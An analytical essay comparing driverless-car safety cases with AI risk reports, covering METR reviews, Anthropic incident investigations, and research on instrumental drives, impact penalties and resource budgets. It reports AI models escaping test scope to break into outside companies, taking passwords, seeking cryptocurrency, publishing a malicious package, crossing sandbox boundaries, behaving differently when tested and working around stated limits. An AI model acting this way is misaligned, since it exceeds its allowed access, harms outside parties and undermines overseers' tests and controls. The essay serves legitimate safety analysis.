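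None of the four has to be conclusive if they fail for different reasons. Mobileye likewise assumed that its three sensing systems would fail for different reasons. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, the researchers could be wrong about earlier models and the current one for the same reason. Anthropic lists greater awareness of testing among the report's limitations, and a reviewer would expect a similar disclosure in a car's safety case.

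Safety cases for autonomous vehicles and AI models differ more in their evidence than in their structure. Waymo can compare its crash record with that of human drivers. No AI developer has a record of catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, so Anthropic has to argue from tests, its models' abilities and its safeguards. But Anthropic publishes much more of its argument than Waymo does.

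### What METR found

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

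An AI model's limited ability protects people whatever the model decides to do, just as a delivery robot's low top speed does. But the robot's top speed stays the same, while developers work to make each new AI model more capable. A safety case that depends on limited ability therefore has to be replaced every time they succeed.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) examined the section on AI automating research and development in Anthropic's February report, and agreed that the risk was very low. But it found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had inferred too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on later evidence, such as its own tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also accepted the August report's conclusion that the risk was low,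 but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Under UL 4600, a safety engineer wouldn't approve a car unless the argument in its safety case supported the conclusion that the car is safe. If a reviewer reaches the same conclusion through different reasoning, the argument still has a gap that needs to be filled.

The reviewers also depend on the company. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, described their work as relatively lightweight and gave the company a right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a separate study, but disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found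 most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Waymo made a similar argument about competitors when it sued to keep parts of its permit application secret.

The UN's new rules for automated driving require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The most useful part of that arrangement to copy for other AI systems would be an auditor the company can't veto.

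### Incident reports and recalls

Waymo's recalls leave a public record of each defect, which the regulator can use to check the remedy. Anthropic's investigation began less formally. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents the next day, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

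That was quick once the search had started, but the earliest incident then known dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. A car crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and a witness, while an AI agent can break into a database without anyone outside the developer knowing. Voluntary searches of stored records therefore matter more for AI than for cars.

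Searches of past runs can also miss incidents. The first search covered 141,006 runs and overlooked the January incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The three original incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those first searched. Most of the runs searched may never have had an open connection, so this isn't how often Claude attacks real companies when it can. To calculate that rate, investigators would need to know how many runs had an open connection, just as NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered.

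The remedy for a faulty model is also harder to define. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can restrict or replace it for everyone at once, but it can't do that with downloaded copies. Retraining may remove the fault, but it can alter the model's behaviour in unrelated tasks, so the developer has to test much more than the original defect.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 has the kind of detail a good recall notice would need. The company trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Early evidence suggested that these exercises might make the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, adding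 a wider set of them cut the median score for biased reasoning from 4 to 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best.

METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently under an initial eight-week agreement, with access to the records and to staff, who may share confidential information. Unlike the NTSB, a federal agency, METR gets its access through a contract with the company it is investigating.

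### Cummings's lessons from driverless cars

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA on safety, drew five lessons for AI in a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. One is that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with coding mistakes. Waymo's school-bus fault is an example, and the open connection in Anthropic's tests was a similar human error in setting up a system. The replacement can still be an improvement, and Waymo's crash record suggests that it has been on surface streets.

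Cummings also warned that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and recent results support this. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but it had never tried an exercise that had signs of being both simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within its scope.

The evidence is more mixed on Cummings's argument that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. Anthropic's research model worked out that its target was real and stopped without being told to, as good judgement would require. But when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. Training has reduced some of this behaviour. In a test of whether models would try to cross the boundary of their sandbox, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The weakness Cummings described is real, but its size varies so much between models that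 the driverless cars of 2023 are a poor guide to it.

Her remaining lessons are that maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it, and that its effects reach beyond the people who use it. Waymo's repeated recalls support the first lesson. The San Francisco power cut is an example of the second, because stalled cars delayed an ambulance and a fire crew. The PyPI package also harmed outsiders. Mythos 5 did not target a particular victim, but it took passwords from a security company that had no connection with the exercise.

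## Using limited goals and resource budgets for other AI systems

Besides restricting where a robotaxi may drive, engineers give its software a modest goal and the car modest resources. That suggests a broader argument about AI safety:

1. A robotaxi's software has a small goal, which ends when the trip does.
2. It follows some rules whatever it would gain by breaking them.
3. The car has few resources and can't get more by itself.
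4. These limits are part of the reason why it does so little harm.
5. Engineers can build other AI systems with the same kinds of limit.
6. So they can make those systems safe in the same way.

The fourth premise is only partly true, since limiting battery charge does almost nothing to make crashes less likely or less severe. A small goal doesn't make a car drive well either. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe also had a small goal. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the kind of limit.

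### A narrow goal can still reward gaining resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its goal gives it no reason not to. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies the same logic to almost any simple goal,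 except "perverse" ones such as turning itself off.

The game-playing robot's goal is narrow but has no end point, since there is always another game to win. An autonomous vehicle's goal of delivering a passenger is met once the passenger arrives. Even so, software that maximised the probability of arrival could always raise it slightly, for example by sending a spare car to follow the first. The goal therefore has to include the cost of such precautions or treat some probability as good enough.

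Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. They divide the world into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

U = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent always follows the plan with the highest total.

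Suppose the agent's goal gives no weight to what happens in one region, and the agent can get more resources out of that region than it puts in, as with solar panels that produce more energy than it took to make them. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, every best plan involves taking them. This remains true if the goal gives the region a little weight. For example, if the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them, and the state of the region can change its score by at most 20, every best plan still involves taking the resources.

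In a toy version, each region is a row of bits, and the agent scores a point for every 1 in the regions its goal covers. It can destroy a bit in any region to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip a bit. If region A contains 0000 and the goal covers only A, the agent destroys all four bits in region B and uses the energy to turn A into 1111. If the goal also covers B, the agent still interferes with B by setting its bits to 1 or destroying them for energy.

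Some critics of Omohundro expect powerful AI systems to trade with people, or to ignore them because resources are plentiful elsewhere. In the model, plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect people, because the agent does best by taking those resources as well as the ones people use. It trades only as long as trade gains it more resources than force would.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent finds the best plan without error and stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can't predict when a system with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The model also doesn't penalize delay, because only the final state counts and the agent decides when to stop. Delay does matter in a taxi trip and in most jobs that people would give to software.

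### When a task is too short to reward it

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a highly intelligent system can have a goal of limited scope and duration. Google's translation software has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version wouldn't need one either. For such a task, pursuing long-term power would waste resources. Drexler proposes meeting people's needs with many separate AI services of this kind, including services that develop and monitor other services. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described present-day AI as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

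A short task weakens the incentive to gather resources, but how much depends on how quickly the resources pay off. Suppose a task would take an agent T hours. It could first spend a hours getting more computers, which would then let it work k times as fast. That saves time whenever

a + T/k < T, or a < T × (1 − 1/k)

A robotaxi can't add a second motor during a trip, but a software agent with a credit card can rent a server in a few minutes. If extra computers would double the agent's speed, getting them saves time on a 20-minute task only when it takes less than 10 minutes. On a 30-day task, it saves time even when it takes almost 15 days.

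Drexler adds that developers who optimise a system for a bounded task will remove irrelevant planning, because planning uses time and computing power. That holds if the developers penalise the system for every resource it uses. If they measure only how quickly it finishes, there is no penalty for using other people's computers, and optimisation could favour taking them.

Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises provide some evidence against relying on bounded goals alone. Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency even though its task was only to find one hidden flag. This shows that a model may seek money during a task that will soon end. It doesn't show that the model seeks power in general, because the money would have directly helped it complete the task.

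Many useful jobs are also hard to divide into short tasks. Keeping a website online, for example, has no end point, and an agent can always make success a little more likely by adding another backup. A company could ask for the same work one day at a time, but an agent with information about the next day's task might still prepare for it.

### A penalty for changing the world

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) propose leaving the goal as it is and penalising the AI for side effects. The AI maximises

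U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world and μ sets the price of change. The task score needs a ceiling that is fairly easy to approach, or a large enough gain could pay for any amount of damage.

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip machine and can score at most 10 for the task. It has three plans, with these made-up scores:

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 10 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 0.0005 |
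|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the machine for a day | 9 | 2 | −11 | 7 | 9.0 |
| Take over every factory | 10 | 1,000 | −9,990 | −990 | 9.5 |

The AI runs the machine if μ is between about 0.001 and 4.5. It does nothing if μ is higher, and takes over the factories if μ is lower. Without the ceiling, the takeover might score a million on the task. The designers would then need a μ of about 1,000 to rule it out, and with μ that high the AI wouldn't run the machine either.

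The safe range can also disappear. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people may report and discuss anything the AI visibly does, and that this attention could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. Suppose these effects raise R for running the machine from 2 to 900. The AI then does nothing if μ is above 0.01 and takes over the factories if it is below. Designers could start with a very high μ and lower it gradually until the AI did something useful, but if the safe range is narrow or missing, its first action might be to carry out the dangerous plan.

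An AI with a very large μ, the penalty on impact, could take drastic action to avoid a tiny chance of a large impact. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* warns of a similar problem in cars, which may make extreme or rapidly changing movements when some costs in their controllers are orders of magnitude larger than others. It compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

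Measuring R is harder still, because everything has some effect on the future. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world where the AI is turned on with one where it stays off. They suggest tracking millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange, on the theory that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. R is then the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. Accidents that nobody could predict add little to R, so if the AI serves apricots to an undecided voter who then swings a close election, its impact should still be low.

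Sometimes people need an AI to have a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and two AIs that aim a laser at it. Each AI calculates one coordinate, and its goal covers only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. The arrangement fails if the AIs can observe each other.

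Armstrong and Levinstein list several unsolved problems. The AI might find a loophole in the definition of impact. It also calculates R from its own predictions, so a change to its prediction software could weaken the penalty. And many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, just as a fleet can injure people every week even though each car rarely does. They suggest a remedy for this last problem, but warn that finding no more objections to a design doesn't prove that it is safe.

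### Rules that no gain can outweigh

A rule can forbid certain acts without assigning them a numerical penalty. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* for training AI systems to refuse some acts however much good they might do. One reason is that a system's goals may be wrong. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a rare case in which the killing is right. If the chance of wrong goals leading to that conclusion is one in a thousand and the chance of finding such a case is one in a billion, then once the AI has reached the conclusion, the odds are a million to one that its goals are at fault. An absolute ban would therefore almost always help.

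Barrington sees other advantages. A ban could stop an AI from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, even if the AI had correctly calculated that this would increase total happiness. It could keep a system that learns by trial and error from trying a catastrophic act even once. It could also require the AI to let people switch it off, without the designers having to make it exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down.

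Barrington's ranking of acts has the same form as a two-level rulebook. The AI first compares how badly each act is likely to violate its duties and uses expected value only to break ties. But almost every act carries some risk. Driving to a supermarket might kill someone, so an AI that always chose the lowest risk of killing would stay at home. An AI that refused only acts that were certain to kill could take terrible risks.

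Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation. If the duty is not to kill and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1 deaths, a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI may weigh the benefits. A 6% risk rounds to 0.1, so the AI must not take it if a safer act is available. Rounding expected deaths works better than ignoring small probabilities because a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people still counts as 1,000 expected deaths.

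An AI could evade this rule by dividing one large risk into many small ones. A hundred acts that each carry a 1% risk of killing someone would cause one death on average, yet each risk would round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI uses up its allowance of risk. With robotaxis, someone would have to decide whether that allowance applies to a trip, a car or the whole fleet. American drivers had about one death per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, ten million trips of 10 miles would kill about one person. If the allowance covered the fleet and never reset, the cars would eventually have to stop driving.

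Strangely, rounding can also favor an action that would be wrong whatever the missing information turned out to be. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, and is aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is in line, firing will kill Amber and save many other people. Otherwise firing will only frighten her. The 1% risk rounds to zero, so if enough lives are at stake, Ronnie should fire. But if Ronnie knew which chamber was in line, he should not fire, whichever one it was.

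Barrington argues that this is reasonable for someone who believes in absolute duties. For an AI, though, it creates a reason not to check the chamber. Checking may lose it the chance to save the others, so an AI that maximises value within the rule does better by staying ignorant. Designers would need to add a duty to check, much as a car should not be allowed to drive faster just because its sensors can't see behind a van.

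One way to build such a system is to separately train a maximiser, which proposes acts, and a vetoer, which blocks those with unacceptable risks, much as a safety layer checks a car's planner. Barrington thinks the maximiser would learn to stop proposing acts that the vetoer blocks, but it could also learn which harmful acts the vetoer misses. Barrington accepts that the AI would have a reason to look for loopholes, so the duties need precise definitions. A duty to leave a one-metre gap beside a cyclist is easier to define precisely than "do not kill", which requires the AI to predict the distant effects of everything it does.

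### Four conditions for a resource limit

A resource limit avoids the need to define harm, but it bounds harm only under certain conditions. If every harmful act uses at least h units of a resource, and all copies of a system have B units between them, they can commit at most

B / h

harmful acts. For that number to be small, a harmful act must use up much of the resource. For B to stay fixed, the system must be unable to get more, something outside it must enforce the limit, and its copies must share one allowance.

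| Condition | Car's battery | Agent's computing | Agent's time | Agent's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm uses much of it | No | Sometimes | Seldom | Yes for overspending, otherwise seldom |
| The system can't get more | Yes, away from a charger | Only if it can't reach other computers | Yes | Only if it can't earn, borrow or steal |
| Something outside enforces the limit | Yes | If the provider meters it | If an outside clock stops the agent | If the payment service refuses |
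| Copies share one limit | No | Only with a joint account | No | Only with a joint account |

The battery meets the second and third conditions almost perfectly, since no software error can create charge. But a car needs less than 1% of its charge to reach a lethal speed, and every car in the fleet has its own battery.

An agent's computing budget is usually a number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Such a budget limits harm that takes sustained work more than harm that can be done quickly. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens. If deleting a customer database takes 500 tokens, the agent can still make 200 deletions. If examining a possible target for an attack takes 1,000 tokens, the agent must stop after 100 targets, far fewer than the roughly 9,000 that one of Anthropic's research models scanned.

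A time limit does little to restrict an agent that can start copies of itself, since 100 copies can do 100 hours of work in an hour. An hour can also be long enough for serious harm, as it was when Mythos 5 published a malicious package.

Money meets the first condition when the harm is the spending itself. An agent with a firm $500 limit can't waste more than $500. But it could spend $20 on a server and use it to attack a company, and the damage might be unrelated to the server's price.

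### Budgets for software agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025. They ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and it cost $47,000. The system had no budget or stopping condition. At the average rate of about $4,300 a day, a $500 limit would have ended the loop in under three hours.

Most developers already have the tools to prevent this. Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents and found that all of them could limit the number of steps and the running time. Seven fully supported token limits, and the eighth partly supported them. None had a built-in way to set a budget in money or to stop agents that delegate work from handing out more resources than they have.

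Ye and Tan propose a contract that specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, tools, resources, deadline and conditions for success and for stopping. If an agent delegates work, the budgets of its sub-agents must add up to no more than its own:

Σ Rᵢ ≤ R_parent

In experiments, contracts cut token use by 90% in tasks that agents repeat and refine, and made it more predictable, with 525 times lower variance. The delegating agents never broke the budget rule. These results show that limits can control resource use, but the experiments didn't measure whether limits prevent other kinds of harm.

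Telling a model its budget is not enough to enforce it. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight limits stated only in their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around other restrictions instead of stopping, though the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

Even an outside monitor can act too late if it checks only between actions. If an agent has used 95,000 of its 100,000 tokens and its next call uses 20,000, the monitor stops it at 115,000. To prevent this, the software must set aside the most tokens a call could use before allowing it, and refuse the call if too few remain. An agent also needs a reserve for stopping safely, as a car does, or it might run out of tokens halfway through moving a company's files.

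Keeping copies of an AI system within a shared budget takes more than making sure their allowances add up to it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns its payment to B, which makes it. A's original payment then goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two, although each step looked reasonable.

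Zhu and Wang's solution is never to refund a payment just because time has passed. The system treats the money as spent until it has proof that the payment didn't happen. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one state:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

A worker that loses contact with the others can spend only what it already holds. This keeps the total within the budget, but money can sit unused while the system waits for proof. Spending stayed within the budget in tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments. Zhu and Wang haven't tested the method in commercial use, but they cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in working systems, which shows a clear need for something like it.

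The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a gateway that checks the budget. If an agent finds another way to pay, the accounts will still balance but will be wrong. A firewall and strict control of passwords therefore matter as much as the arithmetic.

A budget can also limit the number of risky actions instead of the resources they use. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may make at most 20 changes to a live system while it deals with an emergency. This meets the first condition better than a token limit does, because each harmful change uses a twentieth of the budget however little computing it needs. This is like capping a fleet's miles instead of its battery charge. But a single change can erase an entire database, so a company that sets such a limit also needs to restrict how much each change can affect.
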